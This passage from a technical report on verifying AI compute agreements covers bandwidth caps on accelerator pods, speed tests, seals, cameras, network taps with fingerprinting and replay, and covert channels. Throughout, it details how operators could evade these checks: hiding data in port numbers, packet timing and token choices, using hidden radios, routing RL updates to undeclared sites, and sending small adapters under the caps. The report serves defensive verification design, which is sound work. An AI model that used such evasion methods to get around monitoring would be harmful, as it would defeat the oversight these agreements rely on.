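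An inspector should treat one reliable measurement above the bandwidth cap as proof of a violation, even if other tests come out lower. Tor instead uses the median of several teams' measurements, so that one dishonest team can't change the outcome. If a link ran above the cap a quarter of the time and the operator didn't react to tests, three tests at random times would have a 58 percent chance of catching it.

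An operator who does react may be too slow. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 MB in a millisecond, while a capped link with the 7.5 MB burst allowance would carry less than a sixth of that. An inspector who records exactly when the data arrives could therefore notice a fast link even if software slowed it down a millisecond after the test began.

Surprise tests fail if the link is slow by default and speeds up only for the operator's own training traffic, because they would get the same slow result as announced tests. To rule this out, the inspector has to control or examine the device that selects which traffic to slow.

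### Testing every path at once

Testing connections one at a time can miss a violation that appears only when several are in use at once. *SPICE* capped each worker's total traffic in one experiment and set a separate cap for each affected partner in another. With 80 pods and a cap of 1 Mb/s, a test between any two pods would measure 1 Mb/s under either arrangement. But a pod with a separate cap for each partner could send 79 Mb/s in total, not far below the 110 Mb/s upload links that Lidin and colleagues used to train Covenant-72B.

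The inspector can find this by having one pod send data to all the others at once. The inspector can test a pod's different networks the same way. If its storage, management and user connections share one limiter, their combined speed should stay at 1 Mb/s when all three are busy. Nvidia's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes a newer version of perftest that can start and stop tests on many machines at the same time and collect the results on one host.

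Tor has the opposite problem, because several relays can share one machine and each can appear to have the machine's full capacity if they are tested at different times. Traudt and colleagues suggest testing relays suspected of sharing a machine at the same time. *MirageFlow* later described how a group of relays could coordinate their shared resources to inflate the measurements.

Even a simultaneous test covers only the paths that the inspector knows about, so it can't replace a physical inspection.

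### What the tests cost

The interruption depends mainly on whether the model stays in memory. These are rough estimates for one pod:

| Test | What the operator controls between the ends | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's servers and software | Everything | 30 seconds of slower replies |
| Operator's servers, inspector's software | Network cards, DPUs and switches | An hour, plus reloading the model |
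| Inspector's instruments, operator's limiter | The limiter | 10 minutes offline |
| Inspector's instruments and limiter | Nothing, if the limiter is intact | 10 minutes offline |

During the 30-second test, the inspector could reserve a quarter of the link for user traffic, as FlashFlow does. On a 1 Mb/s link, that is about 31 KB/s. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s could keep generating answers at full speed, but it would process prompts more slowly.

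Using instruments, one team could test 80 pods at 10 minutes each in a little over 13 hours, or test only a random sample. The pods keep their models in memory during the test, and the load balancer can send users elsewhere. A test that restarts the servers is far more disruptive because they have to reload their models. Lucid Computing's example rack needs about 13 hours to reload its model at 1 Gb/s, so a monthly test would take up about 2 percent of its serving time. A fast one-way loading link would reduce the loss to a fraction of a percent.

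Frequent retests are worthwhile only if each has a new chance of finding something. If every test had an independent 5 percent chance of catching a cheater, 20 tests would have a 64 percent chance. But if software slows the link automatically whenever a test begins, 20 tests may be no better than one. Retesting makes more sense after events that could change the cap, such as a repair, a firmware update or a switch replacement. A 30-second test after each fast loading window would also confirm that the link had returned to its slow setting. With a window every 48 hours, this would take less than 0.02 percent of the pod's time. Between such events, inspectors can rely more on seals and continuous traffic counters, and add occasional surprise tests.

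### Which limits benefit most

Speed tests are most useful for topology limits, particularly a traffic shaper on a pod's only outside connection. The shaper's rate is the number that matters, and a test checks it directly. That rate can change in minutes, by accident or on purpose. If the inspector supplied the limiter and its seals are intact, a slow result is also good evidence that the limit is working, because the operator controls nothing between the two instruments.

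For a firmware lock, inspectors can test whether the approved version enforces the cap on one device, then use attestation to confirm that the other devices run the same version. Measured bandwidth above the cap would reveal a faulty lock, but the firmware could pass the test and still contain a hidden command that lifts the cap. Tests in the data center add the least for fused limits, because inspectors can test the disabled links more thoroughly at the factory.

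## Monitoring between inspections

Inspectors can confirm only that a data center complied on the day they visited. A prepared operator could remove a limit within minutes or days and, with ten racks joined together, finish a prohibited training run before the next monthly visit. Monitors left in place between visits can record a change when it happens, prompt an early inspection and help establish how long a limit was off.

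An operator who wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to evade all of these monitors every time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Several imperfect monitors may therefore be enough to deter cheating. The argument doesn't apply to a government that has already decided to leave the agreement, and in that case monitoring does little more than give the other parties early warning.

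### Cameras, seals, alarms and counters

| Monitor | What it detects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | People touching racks, cables or a two-position switch | Blind spots, false or missing footage |
| Seal | An opened cabinet, case or socket | Someone repairs or copies the seal |
| Link alarm | A connection that appears or disappears | Altered software, unwatched cables |
| Traffic counter | More data leaving than the cap allows | Other routes out of the pod |

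Cameras work well in a cluster under an interconnect limit because people seldom need to touch the hardware. At the failure rate Meta reported, 80 pods of 72 accelerators would have about ten accelerator faults a week, so inspectors could match most opened racks to a repair record. If they reviewed the footage once a week instead of watching live, they would still have at least 11 days to stop an 18-day run on ten joined racks.

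A camera can't record a change made in software, and the operator might interfere with its power, view or recordings. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency recordings from cameras at some of its nuclear sites, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency later said it could no longer fully account for some of Iran's nuclear equipment. An agreement should treat any gap in the footage as a reason to reinspect the affected pods.

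A seal shows whether someone has opened the sealed equipment, but inspectors usually find out only at their next visit. Electronic seals can also record the time of opening. Many ordinary seals are weak. In the 1990s and 2000s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated more than 200 types, most of them within minutes and with simple tools. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests embedding the inspector's electronics in clear resin with reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' random pattern at installation and check at each visit that it hasn't changed.

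Tamper-evident enclosures extend this idea to a whole device. They are more practical for a limiter than for a server, which needs cooling, heavy power cables and regular repairs. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. The system overview also calls for cameras, sensors or guards, on the grounds that no enclosure is likely to give full assurance against a highly capable attacker soon.

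Switches already report when a port gains or loses its connection, but the operator controls their software. A light detector on the fiber would give the inspector independent evidence. It would raise an alarm if light disappeared from a permitted link or appeared on an unused strand. A failing laser or a technician cleaning a connector would cause false alarms, and a new cable without a detector would raise no alarm. The detector should send regular all-clear messages, because otherwise the inspector could not tell a cut detector wire from compliance.

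A traffic counter is the most direct check on a bandwidth cap. The monitoring program that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested ran on the operator's own servers, but an inspector could connect a counter to the pod's only outside link through an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fiber. A pod capped at 1 Mb/s can send at most 10.8 GB a day, plus any burst allowance, so a higher count proves a violation. The operator could still lift the cap briefly without exceeding that total, but the total limits how many updates the pod can exchange. Counting every minute would also reveal short interruptions of the cap. With the burst allowance from the earlier token-bucket example, a pod can send 15 MB in a minute, while ten seconds at 1 Gb/s would add 1.25 GB.

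A counter can't distinguish answers from weight updates, so it can't detect training that stays within the cap. To detect that, inspectors need evidence of what the data was.

### Where network taps sit

A network tap copies the traffic on a link. A passive tap uses a splitter, while an active tap receives and resends the data, so it can change the timing or rewrite parts of each packet. Cankaya prefers active taps where traffic enters and leaves a data center, because the data rates there are modest and users won't notice a short delay.

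A tap covers traffic at its level of the network and above, but misses traffic that stays below that level. For inference clusters, the system overview suggests a separate tapped boundary around each pod of up to a few hundred accelerators. Activations and KV caches stay inside the boundary, while the tap records prompts, answers, files and management commands. On a pod with an interconnect limit, the tap would sit on the same link as the limiter.

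Larger pods weaken this arrangement. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 TPUs, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one. A tap between pods would then record only the training data going in and whatever came out.

### Fingerprinting traffic and checking it later

The inspector doesn't need to receive the traffic itself. In the proposed system, it receives cryptographic fingerprints and asks about some of them later.

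1. **Capture.** The tap groups the packets on the link and computes a fingerprint of each group's contents.
2. **Commitment.** The inspector stores the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the original data.
3. **Challenge.** The inspector chooses fingerprints at random, perhaps months later, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. **Replay.** A separate cluster at the operator's site confirms the match, runs the declared model on the recorded prompt, and checks that it produces the recorded answer.

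Suppose each fingerprint covers 150 packets, each containing one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first fingerprint covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next fingerprint begins with the remaining 40. To answer a challenge to the first fingerprint, the operator must supply both prompts and the relevant parts of both answers.

If a fraction *p* of the records are false, *k* random challenges will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If one record in a thousand is false, the probability with 3,200 challenges is 96 percent, however much traffic the cluster handles. This assumes that replaying a false record always reveals that it is false.

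These odds make low-communication training very hard to hide. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s generates answers at 17 KB/s and is allowed to send up to 125 KB/s. If it filled the rest of the link with weight updates, 86 percent of its outgoing data would have no declared explanation, and three challenges would almost certainly expose it. If it kept hidden traffic below 0.1 percent of the link's capacity, sending one 8.1 GB compressed update for Llama 3.1 405B would take two years.

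Replay can also reveal some training inside a single pod, which bandwidth caps don't restrict. If the operator served the newly trained model, its answers wouldn't match those of the declared model. If the operator sent the new weights out, they would appear in the traffic as an unexplained file. Replay would miss training done in a pod's idle time if the operator kept the result there. Baker and colleagues propose estimating total computation from measurements such as power use and comparing it with the declared work, but they describe this as technically unsolved.

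A failed challenge doesn't prove cheating. The system overview notes that the cause could be a false record, a random memory error or a mistake in the evaluation software. As with mismatched cable records, the parties would need to agree on how to investigate, and they would first have to measure the normal error rate in trials.

### The gateway proposed in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design for such a tap. Its gateway has to fingerprint all traffic and remove places where the operator could hide data that the fingerprints wouldn't cover.

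Network packets contain many such places. For example, a computer that opens a connection chooses a port number, and choosing 5000 or 5001 can communicate one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, this would carry about 10 MB a day. The gateway replaces these choices with random numbers and keeps a table so replies still reach the right destination. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message.

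If either side controlled the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. If one side chooses 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100, which has a 1 wherever the inputs differ. As long as one side's number is random, the other side can't control the result.

The inspector's processor computes the fingerprints, but the operator gets a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator can recompute the fingerprints from its own data to confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. The operator also controls the timing of the messages to the inspector, and the inspector's processor checks that none of them changed on the way. The only parts that both sides have to trust are therefore simple optical ones, which both can inspect.

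Very short records would let the inspector guess the contents. If a fingerprint covered a single token, the inspector could compute the fingerprints of all roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could recover sequences of up to about seven likely tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or covering many packets with each fingerprint.

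The operator also has to store its records. In a pessimistic example, 100,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and the service sends every token in a separate 200-byte message. The outgoing traffic is then 40 GB/s. Storing a year of this traffic would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. Keeping users' conversations for a year could be a bigger problem than the cost of the drives, because many services promise to delete conversations.

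Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at a data center's edge runs at 100 Gb/s. They point out that other researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 Gb/s and that an inexpensive programmable chip could compute fingerprints at about 410 Gb/s. A pod capped at 1 Mb/s would need far less throughput. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months.

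### Data hidden in the answers

The largest remaining leak is in the model's output. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum and occasionally the next token. An inspector who replays an answer has to tolerate such differences, so the operator could encode data by choosing among the tokens that the inspector would accept.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that this leak is about 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens per second each, 200,000 accelerators would leak 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer.

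The leak is much less useful for training between small pods. At the same rate, a rack of 72 accelerators could covertly send only 14.4 kb/s, so one 8.1 GB update would take 52 days. That is about 70 times slower than openly using a full 1 Mb/s link, which suggests that the tap would substantially strengthen the cap even without perfect replay.

Exact replay would close most of this leak. The operator would have to record the hardware type, the software versions, how it split the model, and how many requests it processed together at each step. A replay could then add the numbers in the same order. The system overview reports a working emulator for this, though nobody has optimized it for speed.

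Other leaks are smaller. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in the point at which each answer is cut off, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day across the whole cluster. Their design does not restrict hidden messages sent into the cluster, because users' prompts can contain almost anything.

### Tapping fast links

Monitoring becomes much more expensive and difficult if inspectors also tap the fast links inside a data center. A splitter weakens the original signal, and many links can't tolerate much loss. Cankaya calculates that the single-mode fiber used for longer connections can usually tolerate losing 10 percent of its light. The cheaper multimode fiber used for many shorter connections can tolerate losing at most 5 percent, and only with direct cabling. Even on suitable links, a loss of about 11 percent would noticeably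 increase failures across a large cluster.

The copied signal may also be too weak to read. On current 400 Gb/s links, a tenth of the light is close to the weakest signal good receivers can read. On the next generation of links, it is roughly two to three times too faint for the best simple receiver Cankaya found, so taps would probably need amplifiers.

There is also too much data to record. In Cankaya's example, the outside training links of a group of 256 accelerators can carry about 205 Tb/s. A tap could instead put a splitter on every fiber and use an optical selector to examine one randomly chosen fiber at a time. The hardware would cost about $25,000 per group, but covering the world's accelerators would take roughly 390,000 selectors, and manufacturers made only about 10,000 comparable switches in 2023.

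Splitters don't work on copper, which connects the accelerators in a GB200 rack. The tap would have to decode and resend the electrical signal, or the manufacturer would have to build a copying function into its switch chips. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach production.

Encryption can also make the data from a tap unreadable. Operators can usually save their keys and provide them later, but some of Nvidia's security features hide the keys from the operator too. These features could help a firmware lock control which devices join a pod, but they could also leave a tap with data that nobody can decrypt.

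An interconnect limit avoids most of these problems. Once the operator has removed the fast cables between pods, the inspector only has to tap the remaining slow link.

### A rate limit compared with a tap

| | Plain rate limit | Tap with fingerprints and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One limiter per pod | Taps, storage and a replay cluster |
| Exposure of secrets | Amount and timing of traffic | Samples of prompts, answers and weights enter the replay cluster |
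| Trust | The limiter and its seals | Optical parts, plus each side's own processors |
| Rules it can check | How much data leaves | Which model ran, and what for |
| Readiness | Existing network equipment | Designs and a slow simulation |

The tap itself can be cheap. For a $9.3 billion data center, Cankaya estimates $885,000 for parts at the outside connections, even if traffic is 100 times higher than expected. This estimate excludes the replay cluster, which poses the greatest risk to confidentiality because it has to process model weights and users' conversations on some hardware that the inspector controls. The system overview proposes isolating three small clusters at the operator's site, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releasing a verdict only when all three agree. The design requires that almost nothing leak from these clusters, because a few bits could reveal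 something important.

A rate limit needs none of this and could be ready much sooner. It also slows training, whereas a tap only provides evidence of it. If the operator decided to leave the agreement, missing cables would delay its first training run.

The two also make up for each other's weaknesses. Fingerprints and replay could expose the low-communication training that Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s cap lets through. A tight cap with a counter seems the better starting point. The parties could loosen the cap once a tap has withstood serious attempts to defeat it.

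### Hidden radios and unlisted wiring

Limiters and taps are useful only if data can't bypass them. The operator could hide a radio or a thin optical fiber, or send signals through power cables, cooling pipes or sound. MIRI aims to limit the combined rate of all such channels to a few kilobits per second, because blocking them completely would be far more expensive. At 5 kb/s, sending one 8.1 GB update would take 150 days.

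Estimates of the danger differ. In April 2026 Cankaya considered leaks from unmodified equipment negligible, citing a fastest demonstrated rate of about 1,000 bits per second at three meters. MIRI's survey, published a month later, cites an experiment that used ordinary computer memory to send 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. At that rate, the same update would take about a week to send, and a purpose-built transmitter could be much faster.

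The maximum rate of a channel is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To hold a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kb/s, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Defenses can share this work. If a metal enclosure weakens a hidden signal 10,000-fold, noise about 150 times as strong as the original signal does the rest.

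MIRI proposes combining enclosures with noise generators, filters on power lines and sensors for unexpected signals. The sensors would force a cheater to transmit quietly, and unannounced searches would make the equipment for doing so harder to hide. Inspectors could also take randomly chosen parts away for X-rays or complete disassembly. In the system overview, the sensors send the inspector only an alarm, which protects the operator's secrets.

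MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. Guards and searches would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built or attacked the complete system. Specialized shielded enclosures already block radio signals well enough, but AI racks need large openings for air, coolant and power. The power filters are the least certain cost because manufacturers make them mostly by hand and to order.

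## Training that fits inside the limits

Even if inspectors have confirmed that every cap works and that no data can leave a pod by another route, the operator can still train a model inside a single pod. It can also use its pods to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, or have an approved model write training data for use elsewhere.

### Training inside one pod

How much an operator can train inside one pod depends on the pod's speed. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a realistic rate for training, 128 of them perform

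128 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴

operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The table repeats the sum for larger pods, using Rahman's figure for the GB200 rack and Google's for its Ironwood chips.

| Pod, at 40% of peak speed | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to match GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 months | 12.5 years |
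| GB200 rack, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 6 months | 10 years |
| GB200 rack, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 months | 5 years |
| 9,216 Ironwood chips, 8-bit | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 16 hours | 2 weeks |

The 8-bit rows are optimistic, because DeepSeek's FP8 run reached only about 17 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak. Even so, a single rack can pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues within months without sending data to another pod, so an interconnect limit alone can't enforce that ceiling.

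A rack could also train a model that is still useful. According to *Born To Be Agentic*, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, so the training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. One GB200 rack would need a year and a half to do that in 16-bit arithmetic. The training state would occupy 16 TB, more than the rack's HBM, so the operator would have to keep part of it in ordinary server memory.

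Interconnect limits work only if a pod is too small for dangerous training, which becomes less likely as racks grow more powerful. A GB200 rack has about 20 times the computing power of a server with eight H100s, which used to be the typical NVLink group. Better training methods also weaken the limits. Suppose a rack now needs ten years to match GPT-4. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, then three years from now the same rack would need only 15 months. An agreement should therefore cap each pod's total computing power instead of allowing one rack per pod regardless of what the rack contains.

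A tight cap on incoming data would slow some of this training. Two trillion tokens of text take up about 4.25 TB at 17 bits each, which would take 13 months to send at 1 Mb/s but only nine hours at 1 Gb/s. The operator could get around the slower cap by training on the same text several times or by storing the text in the pod beforehand.

Small experiments need much less data. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about half an hour on a GB200 rack, so one rack could run 17,000 variations a year and send out the results as a few lines of text. Research into better training methods could therefore continue under any cap.

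### Reinforcement learning on serving clusters

GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each problem several times, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores.)

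*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that specialized serving software can generate rollouts up to 12 times faster than general training software. Developers therefore often run rollouts, which take up most of the computing, on different machines from weight updates.

An essay on slowing AI training describes how an operator could exploit this division. The operator's declared clusters, with 95 percent of its computing power, would generate rollouts, and an undeclared site with the other 5 percent would compute the updates. A hidden share of that size is plausible, according to the essay, because past intelligence estimates of covert military assets had a median error of about 15 percent.

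A rough calculation suggests that 5 percent is barely enough. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, serving uses 20 percent of a chip's peak speed and training uses 40 percent. At those rates, for every 95 × 0.2 / 2 = 9.5 tokens the declared clusters generate, the hidden site can train on 5 × 0.4 / 6 = 0.33, or about 3.5 percent. The essay argues that this is enough because the model learns little from most rollouts and the operator can pick the most informative ones. But it also cites an experiment in which results began to worsen when training used one rollout in 16, or about 6 percent. The operator would probably lose some efficiency, but far less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

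The essay names two obstacles. The first is that rollouts from the changed model won't match the declared model's outputs, so a network tap with replay could expose them. A bandwidth cap alone doesn't provide this check, and it has to let the rollouts through because they are text. The second obstacle is that the pods need each new version of the model, which developers normally update every few minutes. At 1 Mb/s, sending in the 405 GB of Llama 3.1 405B (at one byte per weight) takes about 37 days.

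### Sending only the changes

The operator doesn't have to send the whole model each time. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one reinforcement learning step to the next. A typical update is about 0.000003, too small to change a weight of 0.01 in BF16, so the BF16 weight changes only once enough updates have accumulated in the trainer's FP32 copy. For a model with 7 billion weights, sending only the changed weights reduced each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB with no loss of accuracy. They tested models of up to 7 billion weights, so the saving for larger ones is uncertain.

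Adapters can be smaller still. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to them:

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 has 268 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain only 262,000 numbers. The pod already holds the original weights, because they belong to the approved model, so the operator only has to send *A* and *B*.

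The next table shows how this affects a long training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model, took 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation that rollouts come from a model no more than eight steps old. A similar run that followed this recommendation would need about 1,300 transfers.

| Sent to a pod running Llama 3.1 405B | Size | One transfer at 1 Mb/s | 1,300 transfers |
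|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, one byte each | 405 GB | 37 days | 133 years |
| 16-bit weights changed in eight steps | up to 16 GB | 36 hours | 5 years |
| Adapter of about rank 13 | 1 GB | 2.2 hours | 4 months |
| Adapter of rank 1 | 78 MB | 10 minutes | 9 days |

A 1 Mb/s cap is therefore a serious obstacle to reinforcement learning on all the weights, but only a modest obstacle to reinforcement learning overall if training adapters works nearly as well as training all the weights.

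### How much adapters can achieve

The case for very small adapters comes largely from *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. In reinforcement learning on math problems with Llama 3.1 8B, training a rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. The company attributes this to how little information the scores on the model's answers contain. With 10,000 problems, 32 answers to each, and about one bit per answer (right or wrong), the model has to absorb only 320,000 bits.

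Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Training only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on grade-school math from 76 to 91 percent. Across six math tests, the model averaged 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and 55.2 with full training, so the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training. On a version of Qwen specialized for math, 196 numbers achieved less than a third of the gain from full training. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, in which case it needed less new information.

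Later studies mostly favor larger adapters. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) advises against the lowest ranks. In *SRPO* (2026), adapters of rank 64 and 128 scored between 1 and 4 points below full training on models with 8 and 32 billion weights. But *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that performance was stable at low ranks and collapsed at high ones. The larger *SRPO* adapter for the 32-billion-weight model has 420 million numbers, which would take about two hours to send at 1 Mb/s. Even if the operator needs adapters this large, the updates are small enough to pass the cap. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, calls LoRA "surprisingly competitive" for reinforcement learning.

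It is less clear how much new ability such training can add. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning. The adapters changed less than half a percent of the weights and matched those models on two math tests. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning selects among kinds of reasoning the model can already do. If so, adapters could bring out more of an approved model's ability but couldn't replace the original training. Thinking Machines likewise reports that adapters fall behind when the dataset is very large, as in pretraining.

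The gains can still be substantial. LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source serving software, used adapters to train Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. In 12 hours, its score on AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 problems, rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent (13 to 23 correct answers). The test is small and its questions are public, so the result is weak evidence of gains in other skills. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes using a rank-32 adapter and 64 H200s to train a model on longer tasks that involve tools. The model rarely solved these tasks at first, so it needed training on examples before reinforcement learning could begin.

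Sixty-four accelerators would fit in a single pod. LMSYS also generated its rollouts and trained its adapter on the same accelerators. XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports a claim by the developer SphereLab that one server with eight B200s is enough for reinforcement learning on models with about a trillion weights. There seems to be no independent confirmation, but if the claim is right, an operator could do this in every pod with no updates crossing the cap.

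An operator could also have its pods learn together without a hidden site, by using one of its 80 declared pods to compute the updates. At 1 Mb/s, that pod could receive about 9 percent of the rollouts from the other 79 pods, each with 128 H100s, which is probably more than it could train on. It would send the new adapter to one neighbor, and each pod could pass it on while still receiving it.

### Writing training data for another site

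An approved model can also write text, solutions or code for training a different model at an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating this synthetic data could one day take up most of the computing in training, and that interconnect limits wouldn't prevent it. If generating the data took 90 percent of the total, the undeclared site would need to supply only the remaining tenth.

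The cap does little to limit how much text pods can send out. At two bytes per token, one pod can send about 2 trillion tokens a year through a 1 Mb/s link. Eight pods could produce more text in a year than the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But the text's quality matters more than its amount, and a model trained on another model's answers may copy its mistakes.

Synthetic data is harder to detect than rollouts because the approved model wrote it, so a replay would reproduce every answer. The operator might not even need to send special requests, since it could save the answers its customers receive.

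### Closing the gaps

None of the available replies deals with all three kinds of training.

| Reply | Training in one pod | Reinforcement learning across pods | Synthetic data | More than an interconnect limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate incoming and outgoing limits | Can delay the data | Slow large updates | Little effect | No |
| Approval of every weight change | Only with control of the software | Blocks updates it can detect | No effect | Yes |
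| Random routing | No effect | Slows updates somewhat | No effect | Partly |
| Recording and replay | Catches a new model if the pod serves it | Catches most rollouts | No effect | Yes |
| Searches for undeclared chips | No effect | Help if updates come from a hidden site | Help | Yes |

**Separate limits** on incoming and outgoing data help here mainly through the incoming limit, because in reinforcement learning the pod sends out text and takes in new weights. Against ordinary training, the outgoing limit matters most. Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s, which allows for prompts full of images, would let in a 1 GB adapter in eight seconds. A text-only pod can have a much tighter incoming limit, but no usable limit would stop a 26-byte update. Fast loading windows are a bigger gap, because a complete set of new weights could enter in seconds unless the parties allow only approved models through.

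**Approving every weight change** would require more than the trusted loading server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. An adapter could arrive over the ordinary link disguised as encrypted requests, and training inside the pod would create new weights that never pass through the loading server. Inspectors would have to control what the pod's software does with the data it receives. They would also need a policy for legitimate adapters, because one server can hold many of them for different customers. Banning adapters would be simpler than checking how each was made, but it would end a useful service.

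**Random routing** helps as little here as it does against DiLoCo, because any pod can use the update. With 80 pods, delivering complete copies at random until each pod has one takes about 400 deliveries instead of 80, a fivefold delay that error-correcting codes could mostly remove. Random routing also goes partly beyond an interconnect limit, because the cap itself doesn't need a router.

**Checks on content** do more to limit training, but they have to be very accurate. The essay on slowing training says that current prototypes would let about 1 percent of outputs differ from the declared model's. An operator could generate rollouts on all its pods and send out only the best 1 percent. The essay therefore proposes cutting that share to below 0.01 percent. Its alternatives are to account for more than 95 percent of each pod's computing or memory, or to wipe the memory every few minutes.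 It estimates that developers would need at least a year to work around any one of these measures, though the estimate rests on about a week of research. Wiping memory that often looks impractical, because Amodo Design projects that wiping one server tray would take 43 minutes.

**Searches for undeclared chips** limit the computing power of a hidden site. If the site's share of the operator's computing power fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, it could train on only about 0.3 percent of the rollouts, far below the level at which results began to worsen. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain than look for secret data centers. Tracking would have to be very thorough, because about 80 H100s, or ten servers, are enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in a year.
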